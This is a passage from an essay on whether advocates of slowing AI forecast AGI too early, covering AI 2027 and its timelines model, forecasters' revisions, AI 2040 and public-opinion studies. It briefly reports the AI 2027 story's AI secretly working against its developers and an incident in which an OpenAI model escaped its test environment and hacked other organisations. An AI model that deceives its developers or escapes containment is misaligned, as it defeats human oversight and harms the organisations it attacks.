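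Metaculus provides a different kind of evidence for later dates. Its median forecast for AGI was about fifty years away in 2020. The median fell to 2040 by the end of October 2022 and to 2031 in early 2025, but 80,000 Hours found that it had risen to 2033 by February 2026. The year by which users gave AGI a 25% chance had also moved two years later. If users thought AGI was equally likely to arrive in any given year, about half of that shift would come from a year passing without AGI, even with no bad news. The rest means that users found the year's evidence somewhat disappointing, although AI was beating most forecasts of benchmark scores at the time. Metaculus users moved their dates later even though they are probably keener on AI than most people. Part of the reason may be that the question requires robotic skills, where progress has been slower.

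The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030, including one on whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The AI experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. If he does affirm it, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have done better by a factor of only 1.09 (99% against 91%). Even on the version of the question that runs to 2050, the absence of AGI would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.5 to 1. A tournament can therefore quickly provide strong evidence against forecasters whose dates are too late, but it needs decades, or many more questions, to provide similar evidence against those whose dates are too early.

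## AI 2027 and AI 2040

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, has published forecasts with dates for long enough to allow a partial test of the bias claim. It began with forecasting and later recommended a slowdown. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Eli Lifland, who does much of the modelling, ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard.

### A forecast with two endings

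In April 2025 the project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. Alexander rewrote the others' material to make it engaging. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research. In March 2027 it has a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the programming in AI research as well as the best human, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. Superintelligence follows in December. Chinese spies have stolen one of OpenBrain's earlier models, and the American government is afraid of losing its lead. Researchers at OpenBrain find signs that their newest system is secretly working against them.

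The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on and humanity does not survive. In the "slowdown" ending, the White House concentrates computing power and brings in outside oversight, and the outcome is much better.

AI 2027 says on its front page that the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that the goal is predictive accuracy. A footnote adds that people sometimes mix prediction and recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors write that they "emphatically are not doing this", because they hope the events they describe never happen.

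The footnote addresses a different charge from the one critics make against campaigners. Someone who wants a slowdown would be helped by a self-defeating prophecy of disaster, in which people hear that disaster is near and prevent it, rather than a self-fulfilling one. A campaigner making such a prophecy would also hope to be wrong. The statement on the front page is broader and does cover this case, but on the same page the authors say they hope to start a conversation about how to steer towards good futures.

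They say they wrote the story one period at a time, then scrapped it and started again, with help from about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. They say they had no particular ending in mind and finished the catastrophic one first. On this account, that ending came from forecasting, whereas they added the second because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. They found the hopeful ending harder to write because they had to rescue the world from a difficult starting point.

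Many readers took the two endings as a choice. One, who wanted AI safety researchers to do more advocacy, called the main text an advocacy document and meant it as praise. This reader thought the layout, with a green button for the good ending and a red one for the bad, pushed people towards the policies in the good ending, whatever the authors intended. Another would have liked a third ending about an unrelated danger, so that readers would think through what might happen instead of picking a side.

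The scenario had mixed results as advocacy. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). When an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause AI that seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. People who want a complete halt were unhappy with the good ending, the slowdown. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the scenario but calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles".

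### The year in the title

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the story's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. They wrote in a footnote that their median was "somewhat longer" than the story and that 2027 was something like their mode, the most likely single year. "Somewhat" is fair for Kokotajlo, but Lifland's median was four years later than the title. In November 2025 they added a note about this to the front page.

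Kokotajlo has since described how the group chose the title. In an internal survey, he ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. Earlier discussions had convinced him that the title should be short and contain the year. He now thinks only his third choice would have been better than "AI 2027", and its proposed web address also included 2027.

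Yudkowsky thought the group was trading its credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025, and harming people in the field who had been more careful. He hadn't complained at the time because he didn't expect it to have any effect. Kokotajlo replied that the group had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. Yudkowsky accepted that he might have made a mistake.

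A defender of the title said that the alternatives would have drawn less attention. This nearly concedes the critics' point, since attention has no bearing on whether 2027 is the right year. Another commenter thought the choice hardly mattered, because nobody will criticize the title if AI is obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, and if it isn't, the authors would have been criticized even if they had called the scenario "AI 2029".

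The title *AI 2027* helped to confuse the press. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his date for the end of humanity. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that some of them wrongly compared his old mode, 2027, with a new median. His median had moved by about two and a half years, but the change looks like three and a half when measured from 2027. The project took part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians prominently.

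"Consider chilling out in 2028", a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, started an argument about what would happen to people's trust if the well-known predicted dates passed uneventfully. One participant agreed that very short timelines were getting too much coverage but saw a good reason for it, since the scenarios in which AI arrives soon are the ones that require action now. This reasoning supports publicising early dates because they are useful, whether or not they are likely. Another participant replied that online attention doesn't follow this logic, so the resulting bias is unlikely to be the right size. Someone else asked whether the date in AI 2027 was a sincere forecast or an attempt to scare people, and worried about exhausting the public and crying wolf.

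Kokotajlo replied, "Yes, I honestly thought the timeline was that short." By then he put a 50% chance on AGI arriving by the end of 2028, about a year later than his estimate from the year before. When someone asked what had changed since April, he said the draft had been finished in December and then edited for months.

His earlier statements support him. His median had been 2027 since December 2022, soon after he joined OpenAI and more than two years before the scenario came out. In February 2024 he wrote that he expected to need some money within three years, because that was about when the chance of AGI would reach 50%. This was a public comment and not a bet, but it would be odd to write this about his own finances if he didn't believe the date.

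However, even sincere warnings can lose credibility if they appear to be false alarms. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, so he thought 2027 would probably end without AGI, and Lifland must have been more confident of that. They had chosen a title that, by their own forecasts, would probably look wrong.

### How the timelines model produced early dates

The group published a statistical model alongside the story to forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long, detailed critique of the model.

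One of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon. Each forecaster chose the horizon at which an AI would qualify as a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. The central estimates started from a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave a probability of roughly 40% to steady doubling and about the same to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

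Under superexponential growth, the time needed for n doublings is

months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n)

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months and the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, wherever it starts. The table shows both kinds of growth for three cases. It uses a 2,000-hour working year and leaves out the extra speed-up that the model adds for AI's help with research.

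| Starting horizon | Horizon required | Doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

With steady doubling, Lifland's requirement takes more than two years longer to meet than Jurkovic's. With superexponential growth, it takes only eight months longer. The last row supposes that the best AI of 2025 could do only tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds, which would make it useless, and the superhuman coder still arrives within 45 months. A Reddit user tried that starting point in the group's own simulation, and the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026. (The median moved to 2035, presumably because the simulation also included the steady case.)

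Much of the model's probability therefore came from a curve that gives a date before the end of the decade almost regardless of how good AI is today. In the original version, the authors also treated the 10% figure as certain, although it was one of the inputs that affected the result most.

AI 2027 gave only thin arguments for superexponential growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. One was that people seem to need less new skill to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks than from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, since an amateur can follow tutorials for a week but a year-long project needs someone with experience. Another was that growth would look steeper after adjusting for companies now releasing models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this adjustment makes growth look less steep. If GPT-4 was released seven months after training and newer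 models are released after one, then the models were trained further apart than their release dates suggest, and progress between them was slower.

titotal also objected to using the recent doubling time of 4.5 months when the trend since 2019 was slower, and to a graph the group had shared on social media that did not represent what the model usually produced.

### Lifland's reply

Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, he conceded several points and said the project would pay titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The authors withdrew the argument about release delays, apologised for the graph and promised to explain the model better. Lifland had already revised the model. The new versions gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for the arrival of the superhuman coder, and still gave a 25% to 40% chance that it would arrive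 by the end of 2027.

He continued to defend superexponential growth. He argued that an AI that can do 100-year tasks would need little extra skill to do 1,000-year tasks, so at some point longer tasks must stop being much harder. He thought that even people who were sure he was wrong about this should give superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, if they accepted the rest of the model. He said the model was "unfortunately" the best timelines forecast in the world and challenged others to improve on it. One reader replied that being the least bad forecast was a poor defence, and that the authors seemed to have chosen the inputs to match their intuitions.

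Later data support Lifland's view of the speed of progress but don't settle whether growth is superexponential. METR's 80% horizon from May 2026, thirteen months after AI 2027, was 3 hours 6 minutes. From a starting point of 15 minutes, steady doubling every 4.5 months would have given about 1 hour 50 minutes by then, and the superexponential curve about 2 hours 20 minutes. Doubling every seven months, the rate since 2019, would have given less than an hour. The comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks in between, but progress was faster than either of the group's central curves. Steady doubling every 3.6 months fits the result equally well, so the result doesn't show that growth is superexponential.

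### Weak modelling or a motive

The faults that titotal found mostly made the dates earlier, as one would expect if the authors wanted early dates. Lifland partly granted this, writing that he had tried not to tune the inputs to support what he already believed but had probably done so to some extent.

He was also reluctant to add a prominent warning that the model relied on guesses, because people outside the rationalist community might then dismiss it altogether. He immediately added that this "might be motivated reasoning" in favour of what he had already done. Few forecasters in this debate have admitted such a suspicion about themselves, though his concerned the forecast's presentation and not its date. Kokotajlo and Lifland do warn elsewhere, in *AI 2027*, that "much of this is guesswork".

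Several of their choices fit badly with a motive to make AGI look close:

- Lifland required a ten-year horizon for the superhuman coder, when Jurkovic's lower requirement was available and gave earlier dates.
- Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, although the two versions of the model gave 2027 and 2028. He thought the model might be confused or missing something.
- The group's main chart included a forecast by another organisation, FutureSearch, with a median of 2032.
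- Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028 largely because of the modelling.

In July 2025, after the corrections, Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033. He also cited evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down.

The most likely explanation is that people who already expected near-term AGI built a model that matched their expectations, and had too little data for the results to overturn them. This is a bias, but it doesn't require wanting a slowdown. Kokotajlo already had a median forecast of 2027 when he worked at OpenAI, and an enthusiast at an AI company could have built the same model for the same reasons.

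### Revisions in both directions

The AI Futures Project has published the history of both men's median forecasts for what it calls top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This milestone is stricter than AGI in the usual sense, and some of the older statements concerned slightly different milestones. The figures for April 2026 come from applying the shift of about a year and a half reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

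| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (inferred) | unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (inferred) | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | no new figure |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
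| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | slightly earlier |

In November 2026, as Mother Jones reported, Kokotajlo returned to a date in 2027.

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction only one time in sixteen, so his earlier forecasts were probably too late. In 2021 he had deliberately discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought they were biased towards short timelines or selected for having them. This did not make him a better forecaster, as he went on to badly underestimate AI's progress on MATH and MMLU, the two benchmarks from Steinhardt's contest, and moved his median ten years earlier.

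Lifland no longer remembers all his reasons for revising his timelines in mid-2024, but he thinks it was partly because he had been spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. He may have learned from them or simply conformed to the group. Either way, this is a self-reported case of the social influence that Sempere suspected in people who moved to the Bay Area.

The 2025 revisions are the strongest evidence against the charge of bias. AI 2027 had just made its authors famous for forecasting an early date for AGI. Over the next nine months, both publicly moved their median dates later by years, and newspapers mocked them. People who needed an emergency to support a campaign would have had good reason to keep such changes quiet.

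In April 2026 they moved back towards earlier dates, for reasons that others can mostly check. METR had published a faster trend, new models had stayed on it, and both men shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. (The project defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.)

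One of Kokotajlo's reasons was harder to check. He was so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he reduced the time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, which is roughly a third of his shift.

Revisions in both directions rule out a forecaster who reacts only to alarming news, but they can't rule out a constant bias. Suppose someone's unbiased medians over three years would be 2030, 2033 and 2031, but wishful or fearful thinking makes each one two years earlier. The published medians are then 2028, 2031 and 2029, which move three years later and then two years earlier, exactly as the unbiased ones would.

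A forecaster could also react to both kinds of news but more weakly to the reassuring kind. This is easier to test, because we can compare the forecaster with other people who saw the same news. Between early 2025 and February 2026, the Metaculus median for AGI shifted later by two years. Over roughly the same period, Kokotajlo's median shifted later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The Metaculus question is different, but there is no sign that the two men were slower to accept reassuring evidence than people who were not campaigning to slow AI.

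### Grading the predictions

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it, he predicted chatbots, models that reason in writing before they answer, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also lists errors in the post. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected AI-generated propaganda to increase, which didn't happen.

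Two of these three errors were forecasts that were too late, so the post shows no consistent lean towards early dates. However, it is weaker evidence of skill than its fame suggests. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and people now remember the one who turned out to be right. Alexander, who wrote the review, is also a co-author of AI 2027. Many people now watch the trends Kokotajlo was extrapolating, and one LessWrong reader suggested that he may have had an advantage mainly because few others were watching them at the time.

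Overall, events have so far moved more slowly than AI 2027 predicted. It predicted that by the middle of 2025 AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The best scores by that summer were about 60% and 75%. In April 2026 the project estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed, and in August it put the figure at 70% to 90%. However, Kokotajlo says that AI companies' revenue has grown more than AI 2027 predicted.

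AI 2027 has a superhuman coder arriving 23 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace of progress, it would arrive after about 35 months, in March 2028. At 70% to 90% of that pace, it would arrive between May and December 2027.

These grades show an error in the direction that critics expect, which few other groups of forecasters have made. But AI 2027 depicted the timeline its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their medians, and the medians are a fairer test. In the scenario, AGI arrives around October 2027, two and a half years after publication. Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 was three and a quarter years after publication, which implied about 77% of the scenario's speed. Lifland's median of mid-2031 implied 40%. By the project's own grading, progress has been close to the pace Kokotajlo expected and considerably faster than Lifland expected.

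One reason for caution is that the project graded its own forecast. Another is that the pace so far covers only the easier part of that forecast. The authors made their predictions for 2025 and 2026 largely by extending existing trends. From 2027 on, the scenario depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research, and they warned that this part could go up to about five times slower or faster than they described. Progress could match the scenario until early 2027 and still fall years behind it afterwards.

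### AI 2040: Plan A

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its second large scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, which it described in the launch post as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the delay would work. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. In the early 2030s both countries allow more capable AI, at the same rate and under a shared limit. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and use these to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Around 2040 they give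 trustworthy AI the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons.

A longer delay would have its own dangers, according to the plan. Treaties break down, and either country could use its hidden chips to build a dangerous system in a little over ten years. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let small groups build such systems.

Some readers thought this was much too weak. One commenter wanted governments to ban researchers from publishing advances in AI, and others preferred a delay of more than 25 years. Kokotajlo replied that the scenario includes a longer delay, Plan S, as an alternative that might even be better. Semafor reported objections from people who want faster AI and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Its columnist liked the plan's optimism about economic growth but thought it read "a bit like a fairy tale", with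 world leaders suddenly setting politics and greed aside. Kokotajlo told him that the goal was careful analysis, not persuasion, and told Axios that it was good to recommend what would help even if the audience was unlikely to listen.

The criticism most relevant to bias came from a consultant the project had paid to find fault with its drafts. The consultant argued that AI 2040 is an optimistic forecast, rather than a plain forecast or a set of recommendations, and that its authors had to decide how optimistic to be. Their optimism is selective, since as Alexander describes it, America makes only good choices while every other country behaves naturally and sometimes tries to cheat. Readers can't tell whether the authors want AI to take over important powers by 2040 or just think that nothing slower is politically possible. The consultant had advised them to remove every date after the treaty,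 and suspected that they had again chosen a title because it was catchy.

Labeling AI 2040 a recommendation clears up the confusion that AI 2027 caused, because the launch post makes clear that 2040 is not the date the group expects. But the label doesn't fully separate advocacy from prediction. The recommendation still contains a forecast that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, and the case for the plan depends on that forecast being roughly right. Alexander acknowledges this, writing that if AI is only going to produce a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan doesn't matter.

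There is no sign that the authors moved the 2030 date earlier to suit the plan. Three months before, Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of around mid-2029 for top-expert-dominating AI, with superintelligence somewhat later. The plan's date is therefore close to his own forecast, though earlier than Lifland's. An author who wanted to maximize urgency could have chosen 2028, and plenty of people would have agreed.

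The consultant also thought the authors had accepted the idea of a sudden leap in AI's abilities too uncritically. The consultant argued that over the past decade AI's measured abilities had grown far faster than all but a few people, including Kokotajlo, had predicted, but that AI had changed the world much less than people would have expected from the scores. Kokotajlo answered that he had made more predictions about AI's effects on society than almost anyone, and that they had been fairly accurate overall. He added that AI speeding up AI research is itself an effect on the world, probably the most important one, and that it was happening sooner than almost everyone had expected.

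The project now has a public policy that would lose most of its point if AGI were decades away, and the same people write both the policy and the forecasts. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* came out late, partly because its authors were busy finishing AI 2040. Since the plan appeared, Kokotajlo has moved his published dates earlier twice, in August and in November. Two moves would be in the same direction half the time by chance, and the November one came in a month when METR's report on Anthropic had alarmed many other people too. The project's response to the next clearly reassuring news will be more revealing. In 2025 it moved its dates at least as far as Metaculus users did, so if Metaculus users move theirs this time and the project does not, that would be evidence of bias.

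## People whose policy views and dates do not match the claim

If wanting a slowdown makes people forecast AGI too early, it should reduce the number of slowdown campaigners who forecast late dates. The table sorts a few well-known people by policy view and forecast date, counting dates before 2035 as early.

| | Expects AGI early | Expects AGI late |
|---|---|---|
| Wants AI slower | Daniel Kokotajlo, Max Tegmark | Gary Marcus |
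| Wants AI faster | Heads of AI companies in early 2025 | Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize |

The claim predicts people like Kokotajlo and Tegmark. Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in the Atlantic article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) that "we're two years away from something we could lose control over". People like Erdil and Besiroglu are predicted by the opposite claim, that people who want faster AI push dates back to make warnings look premature. Neither claim predicts Marcus or the company heads. Marcus is the more useful test, because the heads had investors to impress. Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US and Eliezer Yudkowsky don't fit in the table, because they argue for a halt without relying on a date.

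### Marcus and the own goal

Marcus, the psychologist whose criticism of deep learning annoyed some of its leading researchers in 2018, signed the open letter of March 2023. He wrote in *A temporary pause on training extra* that he had "joined in" but had not helped draft it, and asked how anyone would know whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. He did not share the main fear of many other signatories. NPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) reported that he disagreed with people who worried that machines would soon improve themselves beyond human control, and that he was more worried about "mediocre AI" in wide use, including by criminals and terrorists who wanted to trick people or spread misinformation.

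In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, published in March 2026, Gary Marcus argues that campaigners who said AGI was imminent wanted to slow AI but sped it up. ("Doomers" is the critics' name for people who warn of an AI catastrophe.) He says their claims that language models would soon change the world gave AI companies free publicity, which was more credible because the campaigners seemed independent. As he tells it, investors then paid for a promise of AGI that the companies have yet to keep, and the White House came to see the models as critical to the nation's survival. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei resisted the use of his models for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones without human control, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned to OpenAI, which signed a contract that Marcus considers weak. Marcus fears that governments will now use unreliable AI in war, and that people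 will ignore the warnings when real AGI approaches.

It is doubtful how much the campaigners contributed. Marcus himself says only that Hegseth was aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype". The heads of the AI companies were making the same predictions to larger audiences, and their customers could try the products for themselves. Showing that the campaigners mattered would require finding investors or officials who took AGI seriously because of them rather than because of the companies. But some people in AI safety did fear this effect, including the speakers who in 2018 insisted on keeping their short timelines secret.

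If Marcus is right, campaigners who exaggerate how near AGI is harm their own campaign. That makes strategic exaggeration less sensible, but people can still exaggerate without foreseeing the harm. His argument also has no bearing on whether the dates are right, since a true forecast of AGI in 2028 would give the companies as much publicity as a false one.

In a draft from the summer of 2025, he rejected timelines of two to three years, writing that they failed "the sniff test". He listed basic failures of language models, such as miscounting letters and making illegal chess moves, and said it was beyond belief that anyone would fix all of them in 24 to 36 months. That period ends between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so he could still be right. But he also wrote that he saw no evidence of AI outcompeting human scientists and technologists, except in menial work such as autocomplete for coding.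 The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, came little more than a year later. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

Marcus remains sceptical. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he focuses on money and argues that the models may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions that companies are investing. The investment could fail to pay off even if AGI came early, because competition can keep prices too low for anyone to profit.

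His support for restraint has never depended on an early date. In the March essay he said that society should work much harder on AI safety, and that even 10 to 20 years would not be a lot of time. Counted from 2026, that is 2036 to 2046, which is late for a campaigner but still earlier than the LEAP experts' median of 2050. He isn't a perfect test of the bias claim, because he has spent years arguing that deep learning is overrated and would lose standing if AGI came soon. His reputation therefore gives him a reason to favor later dates, which may offset any pull toward earlier ones from his policy views, and nobody can tell how large either effect is.

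### Campaigning without a date

Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, thinks her allies spend far too much time on timelines. In her view, the risk of catastrophe has been too high and too close for years, so people should choose a policy that works over a wide range of dates and campaign for it. She argues that a pause is such a policy because, since GPT-4, the case for it has not depended on AI's exact level of capability. She considers plans that change with every new forecast too fragile.

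She also thinks timelines lead people to make bad decisions. She has seen people drop projects that might do the most good in 2029 and spend months looking for quicker ones, which turn out to be worse. They treat the median as a deadline, but AGI may well arrive after it, and a project does good in every year before AGI arrives.

One commenter agreed with Elmore about the medians but not about the rest. The commenter wrote that most people who will make important decisions about AI don't yet expect dramatic changes this decade, and that well-grounded forecasts had already led some of them, including people in governments, to pay attention. The commenter added that timeline models sometimes give later dates than those heard at AI companies and Bay Area parties. Elmore answered that forecasts are a poor way to persuade officials or the public, because they cause panic and lead people to quibble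 about the numbers. A campaigner who believes this has little reason to exaggerate how soon AGI will arrive.

She doesn't argue from a date, but her argument isn't fully independent of dates. She calls the risk "too close" and says that in her opinion AI is basically at AGI already, which puts her among the people who expect AGI early.

The case for slowing AI rests on the gap between the time until AGI arrives and the time people need to make it safe, so a campaigner does not always need an early date. The gap is seventy years if AGI is thirty years away and safety takes a hundred, compared with five years if AGI is five years away and safety takes ten. One participant in a debate about slowing AI doubted that researchers would solve the technical problems even with 100 years of work. Someone with that view has a reason to want a slowdown under almost any published timeline.

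Wanting a slowdown eventually is different from wanting one now, though. Someone certain that AGI would arrive in 2056 could fund safety research today and ask for a pause in the 2040s. But few people are that certain. The LEAP experts' median answers, combined, imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, although they put the 50% point in the 2050s. A cautious person could think a 20% chance is high enough to start slowing AI immediately.

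Aaronson's *If AI scaling is to be shut down* reports that when the 2023 letter calling for a pause appeared, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that it didn't go nearly far enough and that AI scaling had to stop entirely. Yudkowsky declines to say when superintelligence would otherwise arrive, because he thinks it is easier to see where AI development leads than when it will get there.

Critics reply that he has revealed a date through a bet. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. If money earned nothing in the meantime, these terms would be fair to someone who put the chance of doom by then at 50%. But the bet is also a loan for thirteen years. If p is the chance of doom before 2030 and r the yearly return above inflation that Yudkowsky could earn on the money, he breaks even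 when

200 × (1 − p) = 100 × (1 + r)^13

At a return of 2% a year, p is about 35%. At 5.5%, the money doubles and p is practically zero. The terms are therefore consistent with any probability of doom by 2030 from zero to 50%, and the sum is small enough that he may have mainly wanted to make a point.

Yudkowsky called Open Philanthropy's median of about 2050 badly mistaken, so he presumably thinks AGI will probably arrive well before then. He also disliked the title of AI 2027, so he evidently didn't want to tie the cause to one early year. Someone can consistently reject both dates without having one of their own. But because Yudkowsky hasn't given a date, nobody can calculate a signed error for him. This protects him from the charge of forecasting too early, but it also means his view can't be tested.

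### Whether a nearer date wins support

The critics assume that early dates help a campaign. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a similar idea in March 2024 by surveying 2,440 American adults, whom they randomly assigned to four groups. Three read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no date.

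*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) found that shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss, or support for limiting automation, retraining workers or a universal basic income. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast date were more worried about unemployment than the group that didn't, but they supported the policies no more strongly. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The researchers suggest that people may have found a distant date more credible.

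The experiment was about jobs, so it doesn't show how people would respond to an early date for a catastrophe. Of the policies it covered, limiting automation is the closest to a slowdown. The groups were also too small to rule out modest effects. If half the people in each group of about 610 support a policy, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is between five and six percentage points. The survey would probably have missed a three-point gain, which might still matter to a campaigner.

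Other research suggests that the type of harm matters more than the date. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned dials to show their reactions. In the first round, people supported six safety measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The measures included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch". Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly persuasive to liberals but not to conservatives.

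For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment and hacked other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that a catastrophe that had looked like conjecture in the first round now seemed plausible to them. The firm also changed other parts of the script, so this was not a controlled experiment, and it didn't test dates. But it suggests that campaigners can gain more from describing something that has already happened than from predicting AGI in a particular year.

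The public may not need persuading that AGI is near. In a survey of American adults, *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* found 69% support for a six-month pause on AI development and 63% support for a ban on AGI smarter than humans. The median respondent expected AGI in two years and superintelligence in five. These answers suggest that the public wants AI slowed and expects it early, but both results depend on wording. When asked whether they supported regulation that slows AI, 71% said they did, but when asked whether they opposed it, 37% said they did. The two figures add up to 108%, so some people were agreeing with the question however it was worded. The public's dates also vary by question, and on LEAP's question about 8-hour tasks, the public gave the latest date of any group.

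None of these studies covers the people whom forecasters may most want to influence, such as officials, donors and journalists. Vice President Vance read AI 2027, and a version without dates might never have reached him. But the evidence so far gives campaigners little reason to think that moving a forecast of AGI from 2035 to 2029 would win over voters.

### Mechanize and the argument over money

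Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil worked at Epoch AI, whose data on computing and algorithms many forecasters use. In April 2025 they left to found Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn to do people's jobs. The company's stated aim is "the full automation of the economy" as soon as possible. Barnett said the founders were betting that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary work rather than from "geniuses in a data center".

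The same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released an interview with Erdil and Besiroglu titled "AGI is still 30 years away", which would mean around 2055. The title may not give their median forecast, but a listener who had followed several of the founders' interviews also summed up their view as AI becoming a very big deal within a few decades. If they have since moved their dates earlier, as many forecasters have, they may no longer count as "late" forecasters, without having changed their policy views.

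The founders don't think the risks justify slowing down. According to the same listener, they consider the benefits of automation enormous and the usual fears about controlling AI overrated. In a later essay, they criticised the book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI predict human extinction, saying it relied on stories and unfalsifiable hypotheses, with little outside evidence.

Some people in AI safety felt betrayed because safety funders had supported Epoch. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, stayed but defended the new company. He said he had helped start Epoch to learn more about AI risk and had become more sceptical of it as he learned. He also said he wanted faster progress because it might matter a great deal to some of his older relatives whether explosive growth came in ten years or twenty. This is the wish behind the Maes-Garreau law, applied to family members. It would tempt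 a forecaster towards early dates, but Erdil and Besiroglu, who also want the benefits quickly, gave late ones.

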